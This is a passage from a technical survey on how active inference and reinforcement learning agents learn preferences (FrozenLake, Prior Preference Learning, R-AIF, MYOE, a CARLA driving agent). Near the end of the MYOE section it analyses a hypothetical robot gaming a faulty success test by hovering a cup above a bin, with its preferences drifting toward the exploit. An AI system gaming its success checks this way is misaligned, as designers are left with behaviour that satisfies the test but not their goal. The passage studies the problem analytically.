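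There are few independent tests of this approach. Torresan and colleagues compared hand-written targets in detail, but in December 2025 they still left learning a target with Dirichlet counts to future work.

### Whether a hole-seeker has succeeded

Sajid and colleagues hold that an active inference agent succeeds if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and then maintains them, even if it does not maximise reward. An agent that learns to jump into holes meets this standard, though most engineers would consider it broken. In Sajid and colleagues' view, how rewarding a state is depends on the agent and not on the environment, so nothing about the lake makes the Frisbee the right choice.

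The position comes from thinking about organisms. It is normal for a fish to keep finding itself in water, and no one had to give it a reward function for that. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) generalises this, stating that an intelligent system should produce the observations characteristic of it, and so secure its own continued existence, instead of maximising an arbitrary reward. Sajid and colleagues add that the outcomes an agent learns to prefer must be compatible with its survival, because it has already reached them.

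That last step is the weakest. It works for the fish because evolution has removed the fish whose usual surroundings killed them, but the simulated agent has no such history. When it falls into a hole, the program puts it back at the start for the next episode with its counts intact, so it can gather evidence that holes are its natural home, which no animal could do. It gathers this evidence unusually fast in a hole, because an agent that cannot move makes the same observation at every step. Such an agent would also pass the test of consistent behaviour, as would a robot wedged in a corner.

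*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), a more recent simulation study, directly measured the survival of an agent with bodily needs, including hunger, thirst and oxygen. A rule, rather than a set of counts, shifted the agent's preferences towards a need. The study found that this shift helped in layouts where the ordinary agent struggled but reduced survival where the ordinary agent already coped, apparently because the shifted agent overcommitted to one need. The shift also gave no benefit in additional layouts chosen to be difficult. At least in this simulation, pursuing a preference consistently evidently does not ensure survival.

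The same study is relevant to the feedback in the two-room example. The agent's preferences were never part of the rule it used to learn about the world, but they changed what it learned by changing where it went. It learned about the neglected states less often, though no less accurately. If preference counts were added, such an agent would also come to value what it happened to visit.

A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on survival, is that the agent may not learn the preferences its designer intended. Sajid and colleagues say that active inference "bypasses" the difficulty of writing a good reward function, but here it does so by leaving the goal unspecified. A designer who wants the Frisbee gets an agent that fetches it about half the time, and the standard of self-consistency cannot distinguish the successes from the failures. Sajid and colleagues accept part of this objection.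 They write that ulterior motives are clearly undesirable when someone has a set problem to solve, and that a designer can always place a preference on the reward.

### Keeping a fixed goal alongside the counts

Much of the disagreement disappears when the learned distribution and the goal have different names. Zaghw and colleagues, including Karl Friston, call a learnable table of outcome counts an "empirical outcome prior" and distinguish it from the agent's preference distribution. Fixed preferences are part of the agent's objective, and the agent does not learn them from observations. Friston also co-wrote the FrozenLake paper, which treats the learned counts as the agent's preferences. In the newer terminology, the hole-seeker has learned what usually happens to it, but its designers never gave it a preference.

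An agent could combine both distributions by adding the designer's log preferences to the learned ones. The hand-written target for FrozenLake gives the Frisbee a log preference 8 nats higher than the hole. Five falls would create a learned preference of 1.8 nats for the hole, leaving the Frisbee ahead by 6.2. Cancelling the designer's preference would take 2,980 falls without reaching the Frisbee in between. Experience could still decide between options the designer had no preference about, such as two equally good routes.

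Another option is for the agent to count its actions instead of outcomes. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* describes agents that count how often they carry out each policy and use the totals as a prior over policies, the array E from the previous section. The agent can still form habits, but they don't change the designer's target, which can outweigh them.

An agent can also use experience to learn how to reach a goal it was given. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes agents whose preferences over observations stay fixed while they learn the likelihood by accumulating Dirichlet counts. Such an agent prefers a positive score from the start and uses the counts to learn which states produce one. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) starts from a goal state supplied by the designer and uses Z-learning to learn preferences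 informed by that goal. The agent can then solve the task without a computationally intensive tree search. Although the name is similar to that of the FrozenLake version, "learning preferences" here means working out the consequences of a goal somebody else chose, which is much safer.

None of this helps a designer who turned to preference learning because they had no goal to write down. They could let the agent accumulate preferences in a simulator, inspect them, and decide whether to keep them. This is easy in FrozenLake, where the table has only three scores and 15 time steps, and a preference for the negative score is easy to spot. For a deep agent, someone would have to decode the most frequent latent states into images and judge whether the agent should prefer what they show.

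## Preference models trained on successful demonstrations

The hole-seeking agent in the previous section learned its target from all its experience, including its falls. An agent can avoid this by learning its target only from behaviour judged successful, such as recordings of an expert. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers built several agents this way, and the newer ones rely less on the expert and more on the environment's reward.

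### Expected free energy as a negative value

Many reinforcement learning agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward they will collect from a given state onwards. If the agent always acts as well as possible, the value of a state equals the reward on the next step plus the value of the state the agent reaches. This recursion is called the Bellman equation, and it lets an agent evaluate an action without simulating every sequence that could follow.

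Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, showed that expected free energy obeys nearly the same recursion. For an agent that always takes the best action,

$$G(s_t) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)}{P^*(o_{t+1})\,q(s_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})} + G(s_{t+1})\right]$$

The agent minimises $G$, whereas a reinforcement learning agent maximises value, so $G$ behaves like a value with its sign reversed. The logarithm is then the cost of a single step, and reversing its sign gives a reward:

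$$R_t = \log P^*(o_{t+1}) + \log\frac{q(s_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})}{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

The first part is the extrinsic value of the next observation. The second part compares what the agent believes about the state after the observation with what it predicted beforehand, and on average it equals the epistemic value.

This lets standard reinforcement learning algorithms do the planning. In Q-learning, for example, a network estimates the long-run score of each action and the agent takes the best one. Shin and colleagues show that sharpening the usual $e^{-G}$ rule until only the best action remains gives the Q-learning case. Someone still has to specify the goal, because $R_t$ contains $P^*$.

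### Learning the expert's next step

Earlier agents often used a Gaussian centred on the goal as their target at every time step. Shin and colleagues call this a global preference and show its flaw using MountainCar, where the car must first move away from its goal. In the usual version, the valley floor is near position −0.5 and the flag is at 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the penalty is 2 nats for a car on the valley floor and 3.9 nats for one that has correctly backed up to −0.9.

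Prior Preference Learning replaces the global target with a local one, $P^*(o_{t+1} \mid o_t)$. A network learns to predict the expert's next observation from the current one. The target can therefore favour moving backwards when the car is on the valley floor and carrying on when it is racing downhill. The next section covers a different approach, which fits a single fixed density to all the states an expert visited.

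Shin and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from experts in a public collection of trained reinforcement learning agents. Their tests used MountainCar, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum). Observations in these environments are a few numbers, such as position and velocity, rather than images. They used the environment's reward only to measure performance, which they averaged over 50 runs.

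The learned preference beat the global one. With the global preference, the agent learned little in MountainCar and learned more slowly in CartPole. Shin and colleagues did not test a global preference in Acrobot because they found it unclear what it should be. Removing the epistemic term made no significant difference, and in CartPole the agent without it learned faster at first. (The discussion numbers these variants differently from the table of settings, but its headings make the comparisons clear.)

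The agent could also sample expert transitions when fitting its world model and its estimate of $G$, so it learned about states it would seldom reach early in training. Sampling these transitions improved performance in MountainCar and Acrobot. In CartPole, where the cart stays near its starting position anyway, the agent did slightly better without them.

Shin and colleagues also compared Prior Preference Learning with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's action for each observation. The two scored about the same in MountainCar and Acrobot, and cloning did better in CartPole. In MountainCar and CartPole, Prior Preference Learning beat maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older way of inferring a reward from behaviour. The older method had to divide the observations into discrete cells, which put it at a disadvantage.

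### What a record of transitions leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed because many different rewards could explain the same behaviour. Shin and colleagues suggest that their reward avoids this problem. Their method does always produce a definite reward, but what the expert wanted remains ambiguous. If an expert driver swerves around a pothole, the learned target still rewards swerving at that point in the road after the hole has been filled. Finding out why the driver swerved requires inferring the driver's beliefs and preferences together, which a later section covers.

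Episodes that can end early also cause a problem. The constant that normalises $P^*$ cancels out only when we compare policies of equal length. Here the number of steps varies, so the constant affects what the agent should do.

Suppose that $P^*$ is a Gaussian over a single number and the agent matches the expert exactly. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the agent's reward is about 1.4 nats per step, which is positive because a probability density can exceed 1. If the standard deviation is 1, the reward is about -0.9 nats per step. The narrow Gaussian therefore rewards the agent for delaying the finish in MountainCar, where reaching the flag ends the episode. The wide one gives the agent a reason to fail early in CartPole, where dropping the pole ends the episode. Changing the unit of measurement alone can switch the agent from one case to the other.

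Shin and colleagues' agent learned both tasks despite this incentive. They describe their environments as relatively simple and the learning process as unstable, and they attribute the instability to the KL term.

A camera would add another difficulty because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the robot freezes, its image is often close to the expert's next frame, so the pixel distances described in the section on goal images would barely penalise freezing.

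### Preferred states from pixels

Many robot tasks have a sparse reward, which signals success but not progress. One approach is to turn this reward into a denser target. *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (2021) describes an agent that learns its preferences from the sparse reward function through a form of reward shaping, instead of using hard-coded goal states.

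In *R-AIF*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) combined a sparse reward with demonstrations and applied the result to camera images. They wanted an agent that could handle goals that change between episodes. They considered it impractical to supply images of such goals, so their agent generates its own goal at every time step.

R-AIF has an ordinary world model and a separate preference model. The preference model has its own encoder and dynamics model, but this dynamics model does not take actions as input. It predicts which latent state should come next, while the world model predicts what will follow from a particular action. The world model's decoder can turn a preferred state into an image, so a designer can watch the goals change during a task. Nguyen and colleagues show these images next to the real camera frames for MountainCar and a button-pressing task.

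To train the preference model, the program sorts episodes into successes and failures and gives each time step a number $\rho_t$. In a successful episode, $\rho_t$ is highest at the states where the agent has achieved the goal and shrinks going backwards in time. In a failed episode, $\rho_t$ is negative and shrinks in size going backwards from the end. The main training term is

$$-\rho_t\,\mathrm{sim}(\hat{s}_t, s_t)$$

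where $\hat{s}_t$ is the preference model's latent state for an image, $s_t$ is the world model's latent state for the same image, and sim is cosine similarity. Minimising this term pulls the two together when $\rho_t$ is positive and pushes them apart when it is negative. A second term, active only in successful episodes, trains the preference model to predict the next preferred state. The agent's own successes count as positive examples alongside the demonstrations, so its preferences change as it learns. Nguyen and colleagues call the computation of $\rho_t$ self-revision.

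Assigning negative values backwards from the end of a failed episode can penalize states that the agent needs to reach. Suppose a robot grasps a cup, carries it to the bin, and runs out of time just before letting go. The states near the bin then receive the largest negative values, although almost any successful attempt includes them. Later successes would correct this, but the preference model starts with only a few successful episodes, and the agent fails often at first.

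When R-AIF plans, each imagined state earns

$$r + \mathrm{sim}(s,\hat{s}) - \mathrm{IG}$$

where $r$ is the reward predicted by the world model and IG is the expected information gain about the model's parameters. In most of the tasks, $r$ is −1 until the agent achieves the goal and 0 once it has. The latent state consists of categorical variables, and if the program compares sampled states, with one category active in each variable, the similarity is simply the share of variables on which the two states agree. It then lies between 0 and 1. An unfinished state that agrees perfectly with the preference model earns as much as a finished one that agrees on nothing, so the demonstrations can count for as much as success itself. A variable that records the lighting also counts for as much as one that records the position of a block.

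The minus sign before IG is unusual, because active inference agents normally seek information. Nguyen and colleagues say it favours actions with more certain outcomes. R-AIF also receives small bonuses for varied actions and for entering states whose successors are hard to predict, but the IG term discourages it from visiting states it has learned least about. The world model also learns from the demonstrations, so the IG term probably keeps the agent closer to them.

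### How much the demonstrations explain

Nguyen and colleagues tested R-AIF on mountain car, 13 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and two from robosuite. They used about 22 demonstration episodes for mountain car, 6 for each Meta-World task and 40 for each robosuite task. The demonstrators were again reinforcement learning agents, trained on easier versions of the tasks where they could observe the full state. The table compares R-AIF with DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer agent described in the section on goal images.

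| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 100% | 90% |
| Six Meta-World tasks, such as closing a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Handle pull | 100% | 70% |
| Lever pull | 100% | 70% |
| Plate slide | 100% | 80% |
| Push | 60% | 10% |
| Soccer | 50% | 30% |
| Pick and place | 10% | 0% |
| Disassemble | 0% | 0% |
| Opening a door (robosuite) | 100% | 0% |
| Lifting a block (robosuite) | 40% | 0% |

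The success rates are averages over four runs, rounded to the nearest ten per cent. Two older active inference agents in the same comparison failed most of the time on most tasks. R-AIF did well on Push even though the demonstrator struggled with it. DreamerV3 collected slightly more reward than R-AIF on four of the six tasks that both agents mastered.

DreamerV3 apparently had no demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues write that it improved in mountain car only after random exploration had produced enough successes. In the robosuite tasks, the reward is zero except on success, so an agent that never succeeds by chance learns nothing from it. The 100% and 40% results might therefore reflect the 40 demonstrations more than the preference model.

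In the experiments on R-AIF's successor, DreamerV3 had five demonstrations and also learned to copy the expert's actions. It opened the door in 98% of episodes and lifted the block in 62%. The set-up differs from that of the R-AIF experiments, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they show that an agent without a preference model can solve these tasks once it has demonstrations.

### MYOE and preference regret

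The successor, MYOE ("master your own expertise"), appeared in April 2026. Its preference model estimates the desired goal at every time step, as in R-AIF, but represents it as a mixture of several preferences. A mixture can have one component for each good way of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a single Gaussian would average the two.

A mask marks successful trajectories, so the agent can learn from its own successes as well as the expert's. A second mask marks the expert's actions, and training penalizes the action network for departing from them. The network also takes as input the preferred state and the state the world model predicts. Demonstrations therefore affect MYOE through the action network as well as through the reward.

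That reward uses the **preference regret**. The agent predicts a reward $r^o$ for the state it imagines reaching and a reward $r^p$ for the preferred state. The regret is $r^p - r^o$, the amount by which the agent expects to fall short of its preference. Its internal reward is the predicted reward minus the regret. The developers leave it there, but one further line of algebra, which is not theirs, makes the result easier to interpret:

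$$R = r^o - (r^p - r^o) = 2r^o - r^p$$

The table gives the internal reward for a task in which success earns 1 and everything else earns 0.

| Reward predicted for the agent's state, $r^o$ | Reward predicted for the preferred state, $r^p$ | Regret | Internal reward, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Whatever the preferred state is, success earns 2 more than failure, because the preference model shifts both outcomes by the same amount. If the agent's actions don't affect the preferred state, subtracting $r^p$ cannot change which action is best. It can still make learning faster or steadier, since reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract such a baseline for that purpose. In this case the goal in the internal reward comes entirely from the environment's reward, which is counted twice.

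The result is different if the preference model computes the preferred state from the agent's imagined state, because moving to a state with a low $r^p$ then raises the internal reward. An agent that is bad at the final step could avoid states where the preference model predicts success, since failing there carries a penalty of 1 and failing elsewhere carries none. The developers describe the imagined and preferred trajectories as running in parallel, which fits the harmless case better.

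Either way, the preferred state affects MYOE's reward only through the reward predicted for that state. R-AIF, by contrast, rewards its agent for resembling the preferred state even if the world model predicts no reward there. If MYOE's reward model predicted the same reward for every state, the regret would be zero everywhere, and the demonstrations would guide the agent only through the copied actions, the extra input and the training data.

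### When the demonstrations are poor

The MYOE paper states a lemma that minimising preference regret guides the agent towards preferred trajectories while still allowing it to maximise the final reward if the preferences are suboptimal. The proof has two cases. If the preferred states have a high predicted reward, an agent that deviates from them has $r^p > r^o$ and is penalised. If the preferred states have a lower predicted reward than the agent's own states, the regret is negative, and the agent receives a bonus for doing better than the expert.

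The first case assumes that deviating lowers the predicted reward, which is often false when the reward is sparse. Halfway through a task, the expert's path and a useless detour both have a predicted reward of 0, so the regret is 0 on both. The agent learns that the detour is bad only if its value function connects the detour with a later failure, and any agent with a sparse reward has to learn this connection. The proof therefore shows that the internal reward favours states with a high predicted reward, and that it favours the preferred trajectory only where that trajectory leads to such states.

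The second case is sounder. Under the harmless reading above, the algebra supports a stronger version of it, because the internal reward ranks actions exactly as the environment's reward does. But both cases use predicted rewards, so the reward model must be accurate for both the agent's states and the preferred ones. That accuracy is hardest to guarantee for a preferred state the agent has never reached.

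Prior Preference Learning has no protection against the expert's bad habits. It rewards whatever the expert did, and only the epistemic term could lead the agent to act differently. R-AIF has some protection because its reward can outweigh a bad preference, although similarity to preferred states can count as much as success.

The poor demonstrations in MYOE's experiments were mostly clumsy or hard to transfer. The developers added noise to the robot's actions in some simulated tasks and moved the goal between episodes in others. For the physical robots, they recorded demonstrations with deliberate faults, such as shaking the arm before it picked up a block. They also say the expert was not optimal in a simulated window-closing task. MYOE and DreamerV3 with copied actions both ended at 100% on that task, so the flaw can at most have slowed them down. A harder test would use demonstrations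 of the wrong goal, such as an expert always putting the cup next to the bin.

### Thirty-two tasks and two robots

The simulated tests of MYOE covered 26 tasks from Meta-World, four from a simulated kitchen and two from robosuite, all with sparse rewards. The agents observed camera images and numerical states, and in the kitchen tasks they also received language. Each agent had five demonstrations per task and a million steps of practice. Each agent was run four times, and success was measured over the last 100 episodes.

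Two of the six baselines, DreamerV3 and PPO, are reinforcement learning agents that also copied the expert's actions. A third, LAIfO, trains PPO to behave so that another network cannot distinguish it from the expert. The other three are versions of behavioural cloning that add the agent's own successful episodes to the training data. The published success rates, averaged over the 32 tasks, are as follows.

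| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| MYOE | 88% |
| DreamerV3 with copied actions | 52% |
| Cloning with a variational autoencoder | 44% |
| Basic cloning | 34% |
| Cloning with a recurrent network | 32% |
| LAIfO | 10% |
| PPO with copied actions | 7% |

MYOE's lead over DreamerV3 varies widely by task. On 12 tasks, the two agents' success rates were within two percentage points of each other, usually near 100%. On another 12, DreamerV3 succeeded at most 2% of the time, while MYOE's success rate ranged from 8% to 100%. MYOE seems to help most on tasks where a strong agent with the same demonstrations makes little or no progress.

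None of these baselines is MYOE without the regret term, so the comparison cannot show how much of MYOE's lead comes from preference regret. The lead could just as plausibly come from the mixture model or from the preferred state that the action network receives. If the algebra above applies in its harmless form, these two explanations are more plausible than preference regret, because the regret term would then leave the agent's goal unchanged.

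MYOE's weakest tasks were inserting a peg from the side (8%), soccer (30%), reaching a point (36%) and sweeping an object into a hole (47%). The developers suspect that in tasks such as soccer the relevant objects cover too few pixels for the preference model to use the images well. Latent goal matching also had trouble with small objects. Two other tasks, opening a microwave and sliding a plate back and sideways, averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 43 points. Three perfect runs and one complete failure would give those numbers, so the method may sometimes fail completely on a task it can usually learn.

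The baselines also don't include R-AIF. MYOE scored 100% on lifting a block after a million steps and five demonstrations, which looks much better than R-AIF's 40% after five million steps and 40 demonstrations. R-AIF had scored 100% on reaching, but with three times as much training. DreamerV3 scored 100% on reaching in the older study but 2% in the newer one, even with demonstrations, so the newer conditions must have been much harder for that task.

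On physical robots, each agent practised for only 125 episodes, with five demonstrations of ten steps each. The developers ran four trials per agent and measured success over the last 20 episodes.

| Agent | 7bot arm, reaching a position | PX100 arm, picking up a block |
|---|---|---|
| MYOE | 34% | 89% |
| DreamerV3 with copied actions | 17% | 81% |
| PPO with copied actions | 29% | 78% |
| Cloning with a recurrent network | 0% | – |
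| LAIfO | – | 79% |

Four trials cannot distinguish 34% from 29% when the standard deviation is 11 points for both MYOE and PPO. The difference in block picking is more convincing, although every agent did well at it. Online learning on a real arm is slow and cannot run in parallel, so the small tests are understandable. They show that the method runs on real hardware and suggest a modest advantage.

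### Who decides what counts as success

R-AIF and MYOE both need a way to recognise success. R-AIF uses a function $g$ that takes the true state of the environment and returns 1 if the agent has achieved its goal and 0 if not. The agent plans from camera images, but $g$ can use the simulator's state directly, for example to check whether a drawer is closed. The image-sorting agent had the same advantage.

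The success labels are therefore a goal specification. They determine which episodes the preference model imitates and, in R-AIF, which states it avoids. If $g$ accepts a drawer that is within a centimetre of closed, the learned preferences will too. If $g$ doesn't measure how hard the robot pushes the drawer, an episode where the robot slams it counts as a success just as a gentle push does. The designer no longer has to write a distribution over images, but somebody still has to write a test for the outcome.

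Judging whether a task is finished is usually easier than scoring every image along the way. A person can do it by watching, but how long that takes depends on how much practice the agent needs. At roughly 500 steps per episode, R-AIF's three million steps on a Meta-World task are about 6,000 episodes, which is more than a person could comfortably label. The physical robots' 125 episodes would take an afternoon or so. For a robot that has to put a cup in a bin, this is the first method discussed so far that needs neither a photograph of the result nor a permanent sensor in the bin, but someone has to watch the robot learn.

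Prior Preference Learning has no success test during training, so its labels are less visible. Whoever selects the experts decides what counts as success. The experts in the Prior Preference Learning experiments were agents trained on the environment's ordinary reward, and R-AIF's demonstrators were also trained with reinforcement learning. In both cases, somebody first wrote the goal as a reward function, and the preference model learned it from demonstrations. A human demonstrator would add preferences that nobody had written down, such as keeping the arm away from a plant.

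An agent that learns from its own successes can lose such preferences again. Suppose a robot discovers that it can trigger the success test by holding the cup just above the bin. Each time it does so, the program adds that trajectory to the positive examples. After 995 such episodes, five expert demonstrations would make up only 0.5% of the positive examples, unless the designer gave them extra weight. The preference model would then predict holding the cup above the bin as the desired next state. R-AIF could drift in the same way, because self-revision credits the states that led to a success whether or not the expert would have approved of it.

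Preference regret would not stop this drift. The hovering robot has a high $r^o$ because the reward model has learned from the same faulty test, while the demonstrated path has a low $r^p$ at that moment because the expert is still lowering the cup. The regret is therefore negative, and by the second case of the lemma the robot receives a bonus for scoring higher than the expert. MYOE treats every disagreement between the reward and the demonstrations as the demonstrator's mistake. This is reasonable when the demonstrator is a shaking arm and the reward is correct, but people often use demonstrations because they don't trust themselves to write the reward.

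## A driving agent whose preferences were fitted to expert data

Prior Preference Learning gave its agent a new target at every step by predicting what the expert would observe next. A simpler way to use demonstrations is to fit one density to all the states the expert passed through and have the agent prefer states where that density is high. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, used this approach for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car kept its lane but hit every obstacle. To find out why, they tested the target and the world model separately.

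### The car, its model and its target

The world model is a recurrent state space model, the type that Dreamer uses. Its latent state has two parts. A memory of 256 numbers carries information forward from step to step, and another 64 numbers, drawn from a Gaussian, describe the current moment. When a camera image arrives, the encoder uses it to set the 64 numbers, which gives a filtered state. During planning the model draws the 64 numbers from its memory alone, which gives an imagined state. (The paper calls these the posterior and the prior.)

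The car receives 64-by-64-pixel colour images and measurements of its speed, steering, heading error and distance from the lane centre. Kwon and colleagues trained the model on 96,000 frames of expert driving in two of CARLA's towns, which is 80 minutes of driving if they recorded at 20 frames per second, the rate used in the tests.

The target is a mixture of five Gaussians over the 64 numbers:

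$$P^*(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

The five components can cover different situations, such as straight roads and bends. The mixture ignores the 256-number memory.

To choose its actions, the car uses a version of the cross-entropy method. The planner runs five rounds of 500 action sequences and keeps the best 50 each time. It imagines each sequence 12 or 15 steps ahead and adds up a score that it tries to minimise:

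$$\beta_i G_i - \beta_e G_e + \beta_s G_s + \beta_o G_o$$

$G_i$ is $-\log P^*$ of the imagined state. $G_e$, a proxy for epistemic value, is the disagreement among five networks that each predict the next state. $G_s$ penalises predicted heading error and distance from the lane centre, and $G_o$ is a hand-written obstacle penalty. The $\beta$ weights depend on the task. For lane keeping, the weight on $G_o$ was zero, and the car completed an average of 81.2% of a 378-metre route over three episodes. It stopped at a curve sharper than any in its training data.

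### The target preferred obstacles

A target like this rests on the hope that anything unlike the expert's experience will get a low density. An obstacle in the lane should then spoil the score, and the planner should steer around it. Kwon and colleagues checked this by fitting the mixture to driving without obstacles and measuring the preference gap:

$$\Delta = \log P^*(z_{\text{clear}}) - \log P^*(z_{\text{obstacle}})$$

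The gap should be positive, but it was −24.6 nats, so the mixture gave obstacle scenes about 50 billion times the density of clear ones. The gap was −2.3 nats with images of 128 by 128 pixels. It was −68.1 nats with depth added to the small images, although depth would be expected to help because it measures how close things are. The differences between the three figures may be chance, since each comes from a separately trained world model and the study used a single random seed. All three have the wrong sign, however, and none of the three cars avoided an obstacle.

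The target mixture captured ordinary driving but assigned the wrong preference to something the expert data did not contain. The car stayed within 0.31 metres of the lane centre on average with the small images and 0.17 metres with the larger ones. If these runs used the obstacle task's weights, which switch $G_s$ off, the mixture was mostly responsible for this lane keeping.

### High density and typical data

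A density can be highest at a point that samples almost never come near. One example is a standard Gaussian in 64 dimensions, the same number of dimensions that the mixture scores. Its log density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. A sample's squared distance averages 64, 1 for each dimension, so the log density at the centre is 32 nats higher than the average across samples. Yet most samples lie about 8 units from the centre, and only about one in 7.5 billion comes within 4 units.

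A state 4 units from the centre would score 24 nats above an average sample, very close to the gap for the small images. Under such a target, the state scores higher than almost anything the expert did. A planner that searches thousands of sequences for the best score will tend to pick ones that lead to states like this, which is a case of the over-optimisation that a later section covers.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "typical set" for the region where samples fall, and proposes rejecting inputs that score too high as well as too low. In the 64-dimensional example, the scores of samples have a standard deviation of about 5.7 nats, so a state 24.6 nats above average is clearly abnormal. The test caught several difficult cases, but its success on the same data varied drastically between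 kinds of density model. It would also flag unusual inputs that are harmless, such as a sunset.

This can't be the whole explanation for the car with depth images. In any single 64-dimensional Gaussian, no point has a log-density more than 32 nats above the average for samples from that Gaussian, and the gap between obstacle and clear scenes was 68.1 nats. A mixture can exceed this limit if the obstacle scenes fall into a narrow component with a high peak density. The clear scenes used in the comparison may also have fitted the mixture worse than its training data did.

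Density models have assigned higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones before. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. It gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs, by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,300 nats per image. A model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood. This asymmetry is consistent with *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), which found that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found a similar pattern in diffusion models, which gave their highest densities to blurry images and cartoons, although the training data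 contained no cartoons.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity from earlier work that applies directly to the preference gap. If $P$ is the distribution of clear scenes and $Q$ that of obstacle scenes, the average gap is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q\,\|\,P^*] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,P^*] + \mathrm{H}(Q) - \mathrm{H}(P)$$

where $\mathrm{H}$ is entropy. If the mixture fits clear driving well, the second term is small. The gap is then negative whenever clear scenes are more varied than obstacle scenes by more nats than the obstacle scenes diverge from the target. An open road with changing bends and scenery could easily be more varied than a stationary object in one of a few fixed places. Kim and Yoon support the role of entropy with an experiment in which they added faint noise to the house-number images, and the expected ranking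 returned.

There are competing explanations. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) show how a model can place a very high density on simple data while giving the region containing that data almost no total probability, because the region has almost no volume. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) examines whether typicality is the cause, or whether the models' densities are wrong away from their training data. Another possibility is feature collapse, in which an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones (*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, 2021). Complete collapse is unlikely in the car, because the next repair separated the two kinds of scene.

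Kwon and colleagues did not investigate why their mixture ranked the scenes backwards, so the cause is unknown. An easy first step would be to compare the spread of the two sets of latent states and their distances from the nearest component's centre.

### Repairing the target

They first tried a contrastive preference, which uses a second mixture fitted to scenes with obstacles:

$$\log P^*(z) = \log p_{\text{clear}}(z) - \alpha \log p_{\text{obstacle}}(z)$$

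The gap became +37 nats at $\alpha = 1$ and +1.1 nats at $\alpha = 0.2$, the setting reported for driving. The target now ranked real scenes correctly, but the car still didn't avoid anything.

This formula can fail to define a probability distribution, because $-\log p_{\text{obstacle}}$ grows without limit far from the obstacle scenes. If each mixture is a single Gaussian, the score keeps rising as the state moves away from all the data in any direction where the obstacle variance is less than $\alpha$ times the clear variance. A small $\alpha$ makes this less likely but also weakens the preference.

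Kwon and colleagues then added a detector during training, a small network that takes all 320 latent numbers and predicts whether an obstacle is present. Training the encoder on the detector's errors encourages it to keep information about obstacles. The gap grew to 276 nats at $\alpha = 1$ and 133.1 at $\alpha = 0.2$. If both figures come directly from the formula, the clear-road mixture alone would now score clear scenes about 97 nats higher than scenes with obstacles, which would mean the detector had fixed the ranking without the contrast. The same calculation for the car without a detector gives −8 nats for that mixture instead of the −24.6 reported earlier, so something else in the measurement must have changed.

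| Target | Preference gap (nats) | Average distance from lane centre | Obstacles avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixture, 64 by 64 colour | −24.6 | 0.31 m | 0% |
| One mixture, 128 by 128 colour | −2.3 | 0.17 m | 0% |
| One mixture, 64 by 64 with depth | −68.1 | – | 0% |
| Contrastive | +1.1 | 0.17 m | 0% |
| Contrastive, with detector | +133.1 | 0.61 m | 0% |
| Hand-written penalty and privileged coordinates | – | 0.66 m | 28 of 28 |

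The version in the last row receives each obstacle's position from the simulator, which is called privileged information because the car's camera does not supply it. When an obstacle is ahead, the penalty $G_o$ applies to any imagined trajectory that keeps the car's current lateral position. The penalty has a weight of 40, while the fitted target's weight starts at 1 and drops to as little as 0.2 as the car approaches the obstacle.

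The penalty was one of six mechanisms that used the coordinates. The others included a reflex that overrode the steering and ready-made movements for changing lanes. When Kwon and colleagues removed all six at once, the car avoided 0 of 9 obstacles on one route. The comparison therefore can't show how much the penalty contributed, and the reflex might account for most of the successes. The 28 successes also come from only 11 episodes on three fixed routes, with eight obstacle placements in total. The obstacles never moved, and there was no other traffic.

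On that route, the car without the six mechanisms stayed 0.28 metres from the lane centre, compared with 0.66 metres for the full system. Its distance was smaller because it never left the lane, but it completed only 43.8% of the route.

### Obstacles fade from imagined states

The car with the detector could tell real scenes apart but still failed, so Kwon and colleagues looked at what happened to an obstacle once planning began. They collected 100 sequences with obstacles and 100 without, took the filtered state at the moment of the encounter, and ran the world model forward 15 steps under the car's own planned actions. They applied the trained detector, unchanged, to the predicted state at each step.

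In the table, AUC is the chance that the detector's output is higher for a random obstacle scene than for a random clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Separation is the difference between the detector's average outputs for the two kinds of scene, before conversion to probabilities.

| State | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| Imagined, 1 step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
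| Imagined, 5 steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| Imagined, 10 steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| Imagined, 15 steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

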